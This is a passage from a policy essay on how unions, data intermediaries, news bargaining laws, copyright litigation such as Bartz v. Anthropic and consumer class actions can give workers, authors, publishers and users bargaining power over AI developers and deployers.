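Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News formed a union, the PEN Guild, in 2021 and ratified their first contract in 2024. The contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before management introduces an AI tool that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

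The union complained in August 2024 about two products. One published automatic summaries of live political events, including the Democratic National Convention. The other produced 500-word policy reports for subscribers that cited the journalists' articles. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an arbitrator found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor an opportunity to bargain. He also found that both products contained factual errors and that no editor had checked them. This account comes from the winning side, and Press Gazette also attributes the findings to the union.

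After months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive the summaries, as NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced. This is a stronger result than any of the French works councils obtained, because the journalists could insist on editorial standards as well as notice, and the remedy removed the products permanently. However, the arbitrator did not rule until fifteen months after the first complaint, well after the 2024 election.

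The three contracts differ in how much they settle in advance.

| Union | Terms that already bind the employer | Matters left to notice and talks |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | AI text can't reduce a writer's credit or pay; no writer has to use AI | Licences to train outside companies' models, and any payment for them |
| SAG-AFTRA | Consent for dubbing by replica; minimum pay for replicas that performers supply; limits on replicas during strikes | Each use of a synthetic, with arbitration over violations; training licences |
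| PEN Guild | Human oversight and ethical standards for AI in newsgathering | New tools that would materially affect duties or could lead to layoffs |

In all three cases the union bargained with a deployer or an owner of training material. None of the contracts requires a frontier developer to change how it trains a model or what it charges. Amazon's studio is bound as an employer of writers, but its commitments don't cover the part of Amazon that builds AI. Microsoft comes closer to an exception. In 2023 it agreed to notify the union of game testers at its subsidiary ZeniMax about AI that might affect their work, and to bargain on request, but that agreement still concerns Microsoft's use of AI on its own staff.

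### Bargaining with the company behind the employer

South Korea has tried to reach such companies by changing the definition of an employer. Amendments to its trade union law, known as the Yellow Envelope law, took effect on 10 March 2026. A company now counts as an employer, even of people it didn't hire, to the extent that it substantially and specifically controls their working conditions. A subcontractor's employees can therefore demand talks with the client about those conditions. The amendments also allow strikes over some business decisions that affect working conditions, and limit the damages that companies can claim from strikers.

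A developer that tells a contractor's data labellers how many examples to finish each hour could well meet this test. A developer that sells a chatbot to a hospital probably wouldn't, because the hospital still decides how its nurses work. The maker of software that sets nurses' shifts and breaks would be a harder case. Korean labour commissions and courts will have to decide such cases, and they may struggle to enforce an order against a foreign developer with no staff or property in the country.

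American law has a similar concept, joint employment. Workers on YouTube Music in Austin, Texas, whose formal employer was the contractor Cognizant, tried to use it against Google. In April 2023 they voted unanimously to unionise. The National Labor Relations Board decided that Google was also their employer and ordered it to bargain, but Google refused so that it could challenge the decision in court. Google's contract with Cognizant then ended, and the workers lost their assignments. In January 2025 an appeals court held that the dispute was moot. A duty to bargain does little for subcontracted workers if the client can let the contract expire before a court enforces the duty. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the client to keep the existing workforce, or at least the existing terms, while the case continues.

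Bargaining can also cover a whole sector. In France, fewer than one worker in eight belongs to a union, but collective agreements cover more than nine in ten, largely because the government extends industry agreements to employers that didn't sign them. Hollywood has a similar system without government extension. One employers' association negotiates for the major studios, and hundreds of smaller companies then sign the agreement. A studio that agrees to limit synthetic performers therefore has less reason to fear that a rival will undercut it.

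A sector agreement could also put more indirect pressure on AI developers than a single German company's master agreement, because a developer has more reason to add a privacy setting for every bank in a country than for one. However, the banks might pass some of the cost of such rules on to their customers.

### Data labellers and developers' own staff

Some workers are close enough to frontier developers to put pressure on them directly. Many data labellers work for contractors in low-wage countries. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had paid the contractor Sama $12.50 an hour for Kenyan workers to label violent and abusive text. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, less than a third of the American federal minimum wage.

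In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. They had seen how easily a client could replace them. Earlier that year Sama had announced it would stop moderating content for Meta, Facebook's owner, and dismiss about 260 moderators, while Meta moved the work to another contractor. A group of moderators sued, and a Kenyan appeals court ruled in 2024 that they could bring their case against Meta in Kenya. They may eventually win compensation, but the ruling doesn't require Meta to negotiate with a union.

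A labellers' union would have more power if it covered several countries or represented people with skills that are hard to find. A developer can fairly quickly replace someone who marks objects in photographs. Specialists who check medical answers or legal reasoning would take longer to replace, so even a small group of them might win better terms. But they are harder to organise, because many work part-time from home and never meet.

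Developers' engineers and researchers have much more leverage. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days. The employees had no union, but they had other jobs to go to and OpenAI couldn't operate without them. They used this leverage to restore a chief executive when many of them expected to sell valuable shares. Workers who own part of a developer may not use their leverage to help labellers, customers or the public.

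Open letters, such as "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, are a more common form of pressure. A letter can show managers and legislators that many people share a concern, but a company has no duty to reply. American law protects collective action mainly when it relates to working conditions, so it would protect a petition against eighty-hour weeks before a product launch but might not protect one about how fast companies should build more capable models.

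A union would solve only part of this problem, because the decision to train or release a model looks like the product and investment decisions that *First National Maintenance* leaves to management. A union of researchers could insist on bargaining over pay, discipline and protection for people who report a failed safety test, but the company could lawfully refuse to discuss release dates. Researchers who supervise others would have no right to take part, because the Act excludes supervisors.

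### Who has a union, and how long a contract lasts

Most affected workers have no union to bargain for them. In 2024, 9.9 per cent of American employees belonged to a union, and 5.9 per cent of those in the private sector. Membership is higher among journalists. About one in six at American news outlets were union members in 2022, according to a survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review, and a further 41 per cent said they would join if they could. Freelancers face an extra obstacle because competition law can treat their joint demands as price-fixing.

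Contracts also take a long time to win. Politico's journalists needed about three years to get their first. Once signed, a contract can soon be out of date. A four-year contract signed in the summer of 2022 would have predated ChatGPT and still been in force in early 2026. The studios asked for four-year terms in 2026 instead of the usual three, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed only after employers made the extra year worthwhile. When an American contract expires, the employer must usually keep to most of its terms until the two sides reach a new agreement or a deadlock, but the duty to arbitrate new disputes generally ends.

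The UK's Employment Rights Act 2025 aims to make it easier for workers to organise. If a British employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee. Under the old rules, at least 10 per cent of the group of workers the union wanted to represent had to be members before it could apply. If there was a ballot, the union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40 per cent of the whole group. In a group of 1,000 workers, a union that won by 350 votes to 250 would have failed. The Act abolishes the 40 per cent rule and lets ministers lower the membership requirement to as little as 2 per cent. It also helps unions enter workplaces and contact staff online, and requires employers to tell staff that they may join a union. The changes take effect in stages.

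In the best-known recent case, at Amazon's Coventry warehouse in 2024, the GMB union lost a ballot by 28 votes. Turnout was high, so the 40 per cent rule wasn't the obstacle. Better access to the workers might have changed the result.

Even after these reforms, British unions will have limited control over AI. A union that wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee normally has a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Collective agreements in the UK are also not legally enforceable unless they include a written statement that they are. In 2025, the press reported that about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were seeking to unionise, partly because they objected to military uses of Google's technology. The Act may help them win recognition, but Google could still refuse to discuss military contracts.

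The Act goes further in one respect by providing for negotiating bodies to set pay and conditions for school support staff and social care workers in England. These are small steps towards sectoral bargaining in fields where many people work for employers that no union could organise one at a time.

### Insiders and outsiders

Critics of unions argue that contracts protect people who already have jobs at the expense of those who don't. AI makes this concern more serious. If a union wins a promise that nobody will lose their job to AI, the employer can still save money by not replacing people who leave, which means fewer openings for new graduates. Unions may also represent some current workers better than others. Of the SAG-AFTRA members who voted on the 2026 contract, 91.4 per cent supported it, but turnout was only 19.3 per cent, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted for it.

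The usual reply is that a union contract also covers later recruits and colleagues in the same unit who never joined the union. Good union jobs can also raise pay elsewhere, as in Green, Sand and colleagues' model. Both arguments are reasonable, but the graduate gets neither benefit if the job disappears.

A better reply is that outsiders can lose work and pay even when nobody bargains. Marciniak cites research finding that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to text and image generators lost work and earnings after ChatGPT and similar tools appeared. A strong record of past work didn't protect them. Union contracts didn't cause those losses, and weakening the contracts of staff journalists or actors wouldn't reverse them. Extending agreements to more workers, as France does for employees, might help, but setting pay too high for newcomers could reduce the number of jobs.

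Unions can also bargain for entry-level jobs. The WGA's 2026 contract extends a rule that certain series must employ two writers besides the showrunner during production. It also increases the studios' funding for a showrunner training programme to $275,000 a year. A studio that wanted to use AI for junior writers' tasks would still have to employ the two writers on those series, and they would have a chance to learn the work.

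## Collective bargaining by writers, publishers and other suppliers of data

Hollywood's writers and Politico's journalists could bargain only with their own employers. Authors, publishers and photographers can sometimes negotiate directly with a frontier developer, because they own material it wants. A single author still has little bargaining power, since leaving her book out of the training data would not noticeably change the model.

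### A union for data

Vincent and colleagues propose that people who produce information negotiate through a "trusted data intermediary". It would work much like a union, except that its members would withhold data instead of labour. Existing bodies such as unions, non-profits and online communities could set up intermediaries for whole sectors, and governments could support others. Members would authorise the intermediary to bargain for them, though the proposal leaves open whether they would elect its leaders.

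The members would first have to stop developers from getting their data for free. A developer has little reason to pay for articles it can copy from a public website, so newspapers would need to block the programs that collect web pages automatically. The intermediary could then sell access to the data. It could also negotiate over what the developer may build with the data and what it must report about how the data is used.

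Both sides would need technical tools to bargain over data. One way to value a newspaper's archive is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. Repeating that for every supplier to a frontier model would be too expensive, so researchers are looking for cheaper estimates. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out a second problem, which is that buyers can't judge information without seeing it and may no longer need to buy it afterwards. Vincent and colleagues want systems that hold data in escrow, which could let a developer test the data without keeping a copy. They also want records of where data came from, and tools such as browser extensions that let individuals control how others use their data.

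Vincent and colleagues argue that power concentrates without such bargaining. Information costs almost nothing to copy, but the people who produced it could still earn something from it as long as using it took others a lot of work. A firm that wanted the lessons of 5,000 scientific papers had to pay somebody to read them. AI removes much of that labour. Many people can then find out what the papers contain, but only companies with laboratories, factories or data centres can act on it at scale. Those companies earn most of the return and use it to buy more capital. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which a few actors, or even one, hold most financial and market power. They also doubt that open data is a sufficient remedy, because publishing everything most helps those best able to exploit it.

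Nobody has tested this chain of reasoning as a whole. Its weakest assumption is probably that owners of capital keep the gains. If several developers sell similar models, competition lowers the price and much of the value goes to their customers, some of whom are small firms.

One of the three authors, Prewitt, conceded in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* (2025) that specialised data held by an intermediary is unlikely to be critical to the best general models. He expects the intermediary's members to gain more by using the data to train a smaller model of their own. In his example, a country's public hospitals pool their medical records and build a leading medical AI. This would give people an alternative to the frontier developer in one field, but it wouldn't make the developer pay for web pages it has already copied.

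Collective bargaining over data has few precedents. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* describes two projects by Prewitt's foundation and its partners: a legal framework for a collection of British choir recordings, and a tool that news organisations could use to manage permission to train on their articles. Neither has yet shown that an intermediary can get a frontier developer to pay.

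The projects also leave unresolved how far an intermediary should be able to bind its members. Prewitt thinks it must sometimes override individual members' wishes, as a union does, while the foundation wants everyone to have a right to opt out. Opting out does little harm if few people do it, but when only ten of the hundred publishers in the invented example left, what the rest could win fell by 40 per cent.

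### When joint bargaining is price-fixing

Employees can demand higher pay together because the law exempts unions from competition rules. Authors and publishers are usually independent sellers, so the exemption does not usually cover them. If two hundred illustrators agree not to license their pictures for less than $50 each, American law can treat the agreement as illegal price-fixing, however wealthy the buyer is.

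Vincent and colleagues think this may be the most basic obstacle to their plan, because people who fear prosecution won't organise. They ask competition authorities to publish a "safe harbor" for joint bargaining over data. Such guidance is weaker than a statute, since the next administration can withdraw it and private companies can still sue. Legislators and courts have made firmer arrangements in other markets.

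| Arrangement | Example | Whom it covers | What limits the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for a group of sellers | American farm cooperatives, under the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 | Members | The Secretary of Agriculture can act against unduly high prices |
| Supervised collecting society | ASCAP, which licenses music in the United States | Members, who can also sell licences individually | A federal court sets the fee if the parties can't agree |
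| Extended collective licence | Licences for broadcasting and photocopying in the Nordic countries | Members and non-members, unless they opt out | Varies by country; often mediation or a tribunal |

An exemption like the farmers' would let authors bargain collectively, but it would not require a developer to buy anything. Farmers can manage without that requirement because a dairy needs fresh milk every day and soon loses money if deliveries stop. A developer that already has a copy of an archive may need nothing more from the archive's owner.

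The extended licence suits AI better. A society that represents many authors negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to authors who never joined. They receive payment on the same terms and can withdraw their work. The EU's copyright directive of 2019 lets member states use this method where getting permission from each owner would be impractical. This would be true for a developer that wants several hundred thousand books, because it could never trace every heir. The licence would also bring nearly every author into the bargaining group from the start, which would take a voluntary association years.

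A collecting society can charge only for uses that need permission. Where the law lets developers train on any book they have lawfully bought, authors have no training licence to sell, however well they organise. EU law lets commercial developers copy material they can lawfully access unless the owner has expressly reserved that right, so authors there must reserve it before they can charge.

### News bargaining laws and the option to leave

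Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 was meant to deal with buyers that refuse to negotiate. It allowed the government to designate a platform such as Google or Facebook, which would then have to bargain with news publishers. If they couldn't agree on payment, an arbitration panel would normally have to choose one side's final offer.

This method encourages moderate offers. Suppose the panel thinks A$18 million is fair and the platform offers A$10 million. A publisher that demands A$30 million gets only A$10 million, because the platform's offer is closer to the panel's figure. If it had demanded A$24 million, it would have received that amount. The platform faces the same pressure to raise its offer, so both sides have a reason to settle before the panel decides.

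The government never designated any company. Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, signed private deals to avoid designation, and Bucy (2026) puts the deals' value at between A$200 million and A$250 million a year. In 2024 Meta announced that it wouldn't renew its deals. The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* (2026) reproduces Meta's explanation: "People don't come to Facebook for news and political content". Google renewed many of its deals.

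The government could have designated Meta at that point, but the code worked only against a platform that carried news. Facebook could have banned news in Australia again, as it had temporarily in 2021 (McNamara, 2026, *Amended NBI finally goes before Parliament*).

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 also required large platforms to bargain with publishers, with final-offer arbitration as the last step. Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and The Daily Aus reports that news outlets still can't be seen on Instagram there. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which a single organisation distributes to publishers, in exchange for an exemption from bargaining with them individually.

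Both companies faced the same law but stood to lose different amounts by dropping news. People use a search engine to find out what has happened, and some would switch if it showed no news. A social network can fill the gap with holiday photographs and videos. If carrying news is worth 20 million a year to a platform and it expects arbitrators to award 30 million, it will drop the news and pay nothing. A duty to bargain therefore can't raise the price above what the platform would lose by dropping news. Canadian publishers also lost the readers who had reached them through Facebook, so the failed bargain left some of them worse off than before the law.

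Australia's parliament closed this escape route on 20 August 2026. Under the News Bargaining Incentive, a platform with a significant search or social media service and more than A$250 million in Australian digital advertising revenue owes 2.5 per cent of that revenue whether or not it carries news. The Next Web's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* reports that platforms can reduce the charge by signing deals with publishers. Each dollar paid to a large publisher cancels A$1.50 of the charge, and each dollar paid to a smaller one cancels A$2. A platform needs at least eight deals, and no single deal can cancel more than a quarter of what it owes.

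A platform with A$4 billion in advertising revenue would owe A$100 million, which would go into a fund for journalism if the platform refused to deal. It could cancel the whole charge by signing deals worth about A$67 million with large publishers, or A$50 million with small ones. Publishers as a group would therefore receive more if the platform refused. Because deals cost less than the charge, the platform will probably sign, but it can choose which publishers to sign with. The Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive* describes the offset as non-refundable, so once the charge reaches zero, another deal saves the platform nothing and the next publisher has no leverage.

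A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) concludes that power "hasn't really shifted" because the platforms still decide who wins. That fairly describes any one publisher's position. But the main defect of the old code was that Meta could reduce its bill to zero by removing news, and to do that now it would have to give up most of its Australian advertising business.

The law may not survive political pressure. Meta argues that the charge breaches Australia's free trade agreement with the United States. *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a paper by the technology industry association CCIA, calls for a response that could include trade remedies. Meissner feared that powerful groups would capture their own government, but an American company can also ask its government to pressure a foreign one.

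The Next Web points out that the Australian scheme does not cover AI companies, although they train on journalism and summarise it. Canada also wrote its act with search engines and social networks in mind. Google and Meta build AI models, but the Australian charge depends on their advertising revenue, so training on articles does not affect it.

If a news bargaining law did cover AI, the effect of publishers leaving talks would depend on how the developer uses their articles. A chatbot that answers questions about the day's news needs new reporting every day, so publishers who block it together can make its answers noticeably worse. A developer that has finished training on old articles keeps the benefit even if talks fail. Publishers can withhold material from its next model, but to get paid for the existing one they generally have to show that the developer broke the law.

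### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three American authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic's defence was fair use, the American rule that sometimes lets people use copyrighted work without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, and so was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate websites and kept them as a permanent library, including copies it had decided never to train on. His *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) rejected the company's argument that the library was excusable because some of the books would eventually be used for training. Anthropic's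 liability came from how it had obtained and stored the books, not from what its models learned from them.

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies and let the three authors represent others in the same position. American law usually sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. For the 482,460 works eventually covered, that range runs from about $362 million to more than $72 billion. A court was unlikely to award the maximum, and judges have warned that multi-billion-dollar awards of this kind may be unconstitutional. But Anthropic still had a strong reason to settle, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work.

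The lawsuit also solved the authors' organising problem. Because a court had joined their claims, they could act together without an exemption from competition law. The settlement automatically included every eligible owner who didn't opt out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records valid, timely withdrawals for 1,802 works, fewer than one in 250. By April 2026, people had claimed payment for 91.3 per cent of the works, coverage that few unions approach.

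Owners of pirated books qualified for the settlement only if they had registered the book with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication and, roughly speaking, before Anthropic downloaded it. Several Italian publishers, including Longanesi and Garzanti, were among those who asked the court to include more owners, but Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who approved the settlement in July 2026, refused. Excluded owners can still sue separately, but those who registered late or not at all generally can't claim the fixed damages that made this case so threatening to Anthropic.

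The first payments went out in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026), the novelist Courtney Milan reported a first instalment of about $2,200 per work, to be split among everyone with rights in the book. The rest should follow early in 2027, after Anthropic has paid in full. The judge awarded the lawyers about $101.56 million of the $187.5 million they had requested in fees, which left more money for authors.

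The settlement does not license Anthropic to use the books. The company must destroy the pirated files, and authors keep any claims about what its models produce or about its conduct since 25 August 2025. Some authors asked for a licensing scheme, credit for sources in the chatbot's answers or the deletion of models. The judge replied that the settlement could not provide these. Anthropic says it didn't use the two pirated collections in the case to train any model it has released commercially. By that account, the $1.5 billion does not pay for training those models either.

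A lawsuit like this would also be hard to turn into a continuing licence. In 2011 a court rejected a proposed settlement over Google's scanning of books, partly because it would have released future claims (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026).

Alsup's ruling also lets a developer cheaply buy and scan used books instead of negotiating with authors. At $10 a copy, buying one copy of each of the 482,460 works would cost less than $5 million, excluding scanning, and the authors would receive none of it. He accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to that income. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, objected in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* that this market already exists.

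### Whether lawful training stays free

The objection has since gained some support, though not yet in a case about a chatbot. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the start-up ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of 2,243 summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, when it used them to train a competing search tool. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) highlights one of the court's reasons, which was that the copying harmed a developing market for licensing the summaries as training data, even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed them to anyone else.

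That is hard to reconcile with Alsup's view. Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided a similar case about Meta two days after Alsup's ruling, also refused to count lost training fees, because he thought the argument was circular. If a missing fee counts as harm, almost any unpaid use becomes harmful, since an owner can always say that the user should have paid. The Third Circuit did not answer this point. It had already found that ROSS used the summaries for much the same purpose as Westlaw did, and it distinguished ROSS's tool, which only retrieved passages from court decisions, from AI that writes new text.

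Chhabria offered authors another argument, based on harm to the market for their books. Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competing authors. In an order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Chhabria replied that teaching children has nothing like the same effect on the market, because a model can flood it with competing books. The thirteen authors in his case lost because they offered no meaningful evidence of this, but he wrote that companies will generally need to pay, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). OpenAI asked a New York court in September 2026 to rule that its own training was fair use.

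Until higher courts decide, both sides are bargaining without knowing who would win in court. This uncertainty gives authors some leverage even if they would eventually lose, since a developer may pay to avoid the risk of losing. It also makes developers wary of the terms they sign. Baker Botts warns that existing licences may become evidence in later cases, so a developer that pays one publisher may help another prove that a market for licences exists.

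### Substitutes, large owners and small developers

The easiest objection to collective bargaining over data is that developers don't need any particular source. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained on other books, or on none, though he noted that even a model trained mostly on other text would have needed hundreds of thousands of books. As with the hundred publishers, the objection is much stronger against an author who bargains alone than against a society that represents most authors. Prewitt adds that even an intermediary has leverage only if its data is unique. A national archive of medical scans might qualify, but a collection of recipes almost certainly wouldn't.

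Critics can also point out that much of the money goes to large owners. In the Bartz settlement, many authors must share each payment with a publisher. The Authors Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, says in NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout* that textbook authors receive only 10 to 15 per cent, or $300 to $450 out of $3,000. The novelist April Henry, who has 22 books in the settlement, expects $20,000 or somewhat more, less than a third of the total for those books. She says HarperCollins claimed part of the payment for a novel whose rights had returned to her in 2007. Rasenberger blames poor records more than greed. A court-appointed official settles disputes that the owners can't resolve.

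These shares mostly follow contracts that authors signed years before anyone considered training a language model. Bargaining with the developer increases the total to be shared but doesn't change the author's position against her publisher. Hollywood's writers have the same problem with the studios that license their scripts. Their 2026 contract gives them only notice and a discussion about payment.

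Australia's new fund distributes 90 per cent of its money to news companies according to how many people they employ to report, verify or edit core news. Regulations can set how much freelancers count towards that number. Companies must keep up their staff numbers for the following year. These rules partly address the worry that payments to publishers never reach journalists, but they protect jobs without requiring higher pay. Small and medium-sized companies get a 20 per cent bonus per worker, but a newsroom of 1,000 would still receive about 83 times as much as a newsroom of ten. Half of the remaining 10 per cent goes to very small publishers, and the other half to the news agency Australian Associated Press.

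The most serious objection is that high licence fees might protect the companies whose power they were meant to limit. At $3,000 each, 300,000 books would cost $900 million. Infobae reports that Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion when it listed its shares, so it could pay this with about one per cent of the proceeds. A university laboratory or a new company couldn't pay it. The $3,000 figure is probably a poor guide to the price of an ordinary licence, because it reflects the threat of damages for piracy, but even a tenth of it would exclude many smaller developers.

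Vincent and colleagues have a partial answer. Intermediaries could put some data into a commons that everyone except the market leaders may use freely, much as EU law places extra duties on very large online platforms. Or a society could charge developers a percentage of revenue, so one with no customers would owe nothing. This brings back some of the hold-up problem, but it doesn't keep newcomers out.

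The ROSS case shows why these terms matter. Thomson Reuters, a large information company, defeated ROSS, a start-up that wanted to compete with it, and was using the same summaries to train its own AI products. Thomson Reuters was entitled to refuse ROSS a licence and had a sensible reason to do so. ASCAP can't refuse a music service in that way, because its agreement with the US government requires it to offer a licence to anyone who applies.

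## Consumer and business-customer rights

The authors who sued Anthropic had strong leverage because American copyright law sets a minimum payment for each infringed book. A consumer who has overpaid for a chatbot has usually lost a few euros and cannot claim a similar minimum.

Suppose a developer wrongly charges 5 million users €20 each, and suing costs a user €200 in fees and lost time. Nobody sues, because even a user who won would be €180 worse off, and the developer keeps €100 million. A single action for all the users might cost €5 million, or €1 per user, and recover the full €100 million.

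That action may still not go ahead if it covers only people who sign up. If 2 per cent do, their claims are worth €2 million, less than the case costs. The claims match the cost only when 5 per cent, or 250,000 people, sign up. If the law includes everyone who doesn't opt out, the case no longer depends on how many people sign up.

Someone also has to risk the €5 million. A consumer association that passes all the money on to users gains nothing by winning, and in most of Europe it must also pay the other side's costs if it loses. An investor might fund the case in return for 20 per cent of the award. With an even chance of winning and costs of €5 million on each side, the investor would gain €20 million or lose €10 million, which is a good bet. If only 250,000 people had signed up, the investor would gain €1 million from a win but still lose €10 million from a defeat.

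People sue on their own when the award is large enough. OLG Naumburg's *Schadensersatz wegen unerlaubter Datenverarbeitung durch Meta* (2026) announces damages for individuals whom Meta had tracked across thousands of websites and apps, even when they weren't logged in to Facebook. In another German data-protection case, an appeals court in Bavaria awarded one claimant €750 but left each side to pay its own lawyers.

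### Ways to combine small claims

Legislators and lawyers have found several ways around the problem.

| Route | Who starts it | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| EU representative action | An approved body, such as a consumer association | A ban on the conduct; compensation |
| Complaint under the GDPR | An individual, or a non-profit acting for one | An order or fine from a regulator, but no compensation |
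| US class action | One or a few consumers, on behalf of all | Damages; a ban on the conduct |
| Mass arbitration | Thousands of consumers, each with a separate claim | Individual awards, and high fees for the company |
| UK super-complaint | A consumer body chosen by ministers | A public answer from the regulator within 90 days |

Since June 2023, every EU country has had to let approved bodies bring representative actions over breaches of a long list of EU laws, including the GDPR. Each country decides whether consumers must sign up to join a claim for compensation. Germany requires them to, while the Netherlands generally includes its residents unless they opt out. In the invented example, whether anyone brings the case could depend on which rule applies.

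American class actions normally include everyone who doesn't opt out, so companies have tried to keep consumers out of court. Their standard terms send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid customers to combine their claims. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), where customers had complained about a $30.22 charge on a phone advertised as free. It enforced another in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), even though the shopkeepers needed an economic study costing at least several hundred thousand dollars to prove claims worth less than $40,000 each. EU law generally treats clauses that force consumers into arbitration as unfair.

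Lawyers then found that they could put pressure on companies by filing thousands of claims at once, because arbitration clauses often made the company pay most of the fees. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, at $1,900 in fees for each. At that rate, a company facing claims from 10,000 consumers who had each lost $20 would owe $19 million in fees over losses of $200,000. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 claims, many over recordings made by its voice assistant Alexa. Other companies rewrote their clauses. OpenAI's US terms, for example, have provided for similar claims to proceed in batches of up to 50, which reduces the fees and therefore the pressure to settle.

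In Britain, a consumer body such as Citizens Advice can make a super-complaint, which tells the competition regulator, without going to court, that some feature of a market seems to be significantly harming consumers. The regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days, although it may decide to do nothing. In 2018 Citizens Advice used the procedure to complain that companies charged loyal customers more than new ones, and the financial regulator later banned the practice in home and motor insurance. The procedure would suit a similar complaint about AI subscriptions well, because a consumer body can describe the harm to a whole market without proving each user's loss.

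### Class actions by chatbot users

Subscribers to AI services have had some early success in American courts, mostly on familiar consumer issues. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports on customers who say Anthropic misled them about how much they could use its chatbot, Claude, on the most expensive plans. A magistrate judge in California narrowed the case but let it continue, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading".

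ChatGPT users had less success challenging market power. They claimed that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, the judge refused to send the dispute to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. Subscribers can compare an advertisement with the service they received, but would find it much harder to show how a contract between two companies affected a chatbot's price or quality.

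Privacy claims had mixed results in 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Year In Review*. *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* (Batt, 2026) describes a proposed class action against Meta, Google and the AI search company Perplexity. The plaintiff, who had asked Perplexity's chatbot for legal and financial advice, alleges that tracking software passed complete transcripts of users' conversations to Meta and Google, even when users had chosen an "Incognito" mode. He also says that Perplexity's landing page had no link to its terms, which could help him if the company tried to rely on an arbitration clause in those terms.

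Class actions work best when a statute fixes a sum for each violation, as in the Bartz settlement, which Duane Morris' *DMCAR Trend #9* ranks as the largest class action settlement of 2025. Without a fixed sum, a court has to decide how much a leaked conversation is worth, and many users may be unable to show they lost money.

### The attempt to stop Meta training on users' posts

In June 2024 Meta told its European users that it would train AI on their Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, asked the company to wait. Meta waited almost a year, improved its objection form and took steps to remove identifying details from the data. Noyb was not Meta's only critic, but the delay and these changes were more than consumer groups later won in court.

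On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would start on 27 May, using public posts by adults. The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia sent a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an interim ban on 12 May, as heise online's *Urgent decision* reports. It made two main arguments to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne:

- *Privacy.* Meta had not asked for consent. It relied on its "legitimate interest", which the GDPR accepts only if the company needs the data and users' interests don't outweigh its own. The association said that Meta could use anonymised or artificial data. It added that many posts contain sensitive facts, such as illnesses, which the GDPR protects more strictly.
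- *Market power.* The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to combine personal data from two of their services without consent. Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set.

The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected it the next day. It held that a platform "combines" data only if it links information about the same person, and that Meta would not do this by pooling partly de-identified fragments. Under the GDPR, it accepted Meta's commercial interest as legitimate and saw no equally good alternative to using real posts. It also noted that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private.

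The judges agreed with the association that people who posted before June 2024 could not have expected Meta to train AI on their posts, that removing data from a finished model is difficult, and that someone who appears in another user's photograph has no way to object. They still gave more weight to Meta's interest, partly because the EU has declared that it wants to lead the world in trustworthy AI.

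The judges had the most trouble with sensitive data. People who publish facts about their own health lose the stricter protection for those facts, but friends and relatives they write about do not. The court applied a rule from cases about search engines and held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies only after the person concerned asks for removal. heise online's *Cologne ruling* notes that the judges weren't entirely sure of this. The comparison with search engines is weak because people can search for their own names and find pages to complain about, but they can't search Meta's training data.

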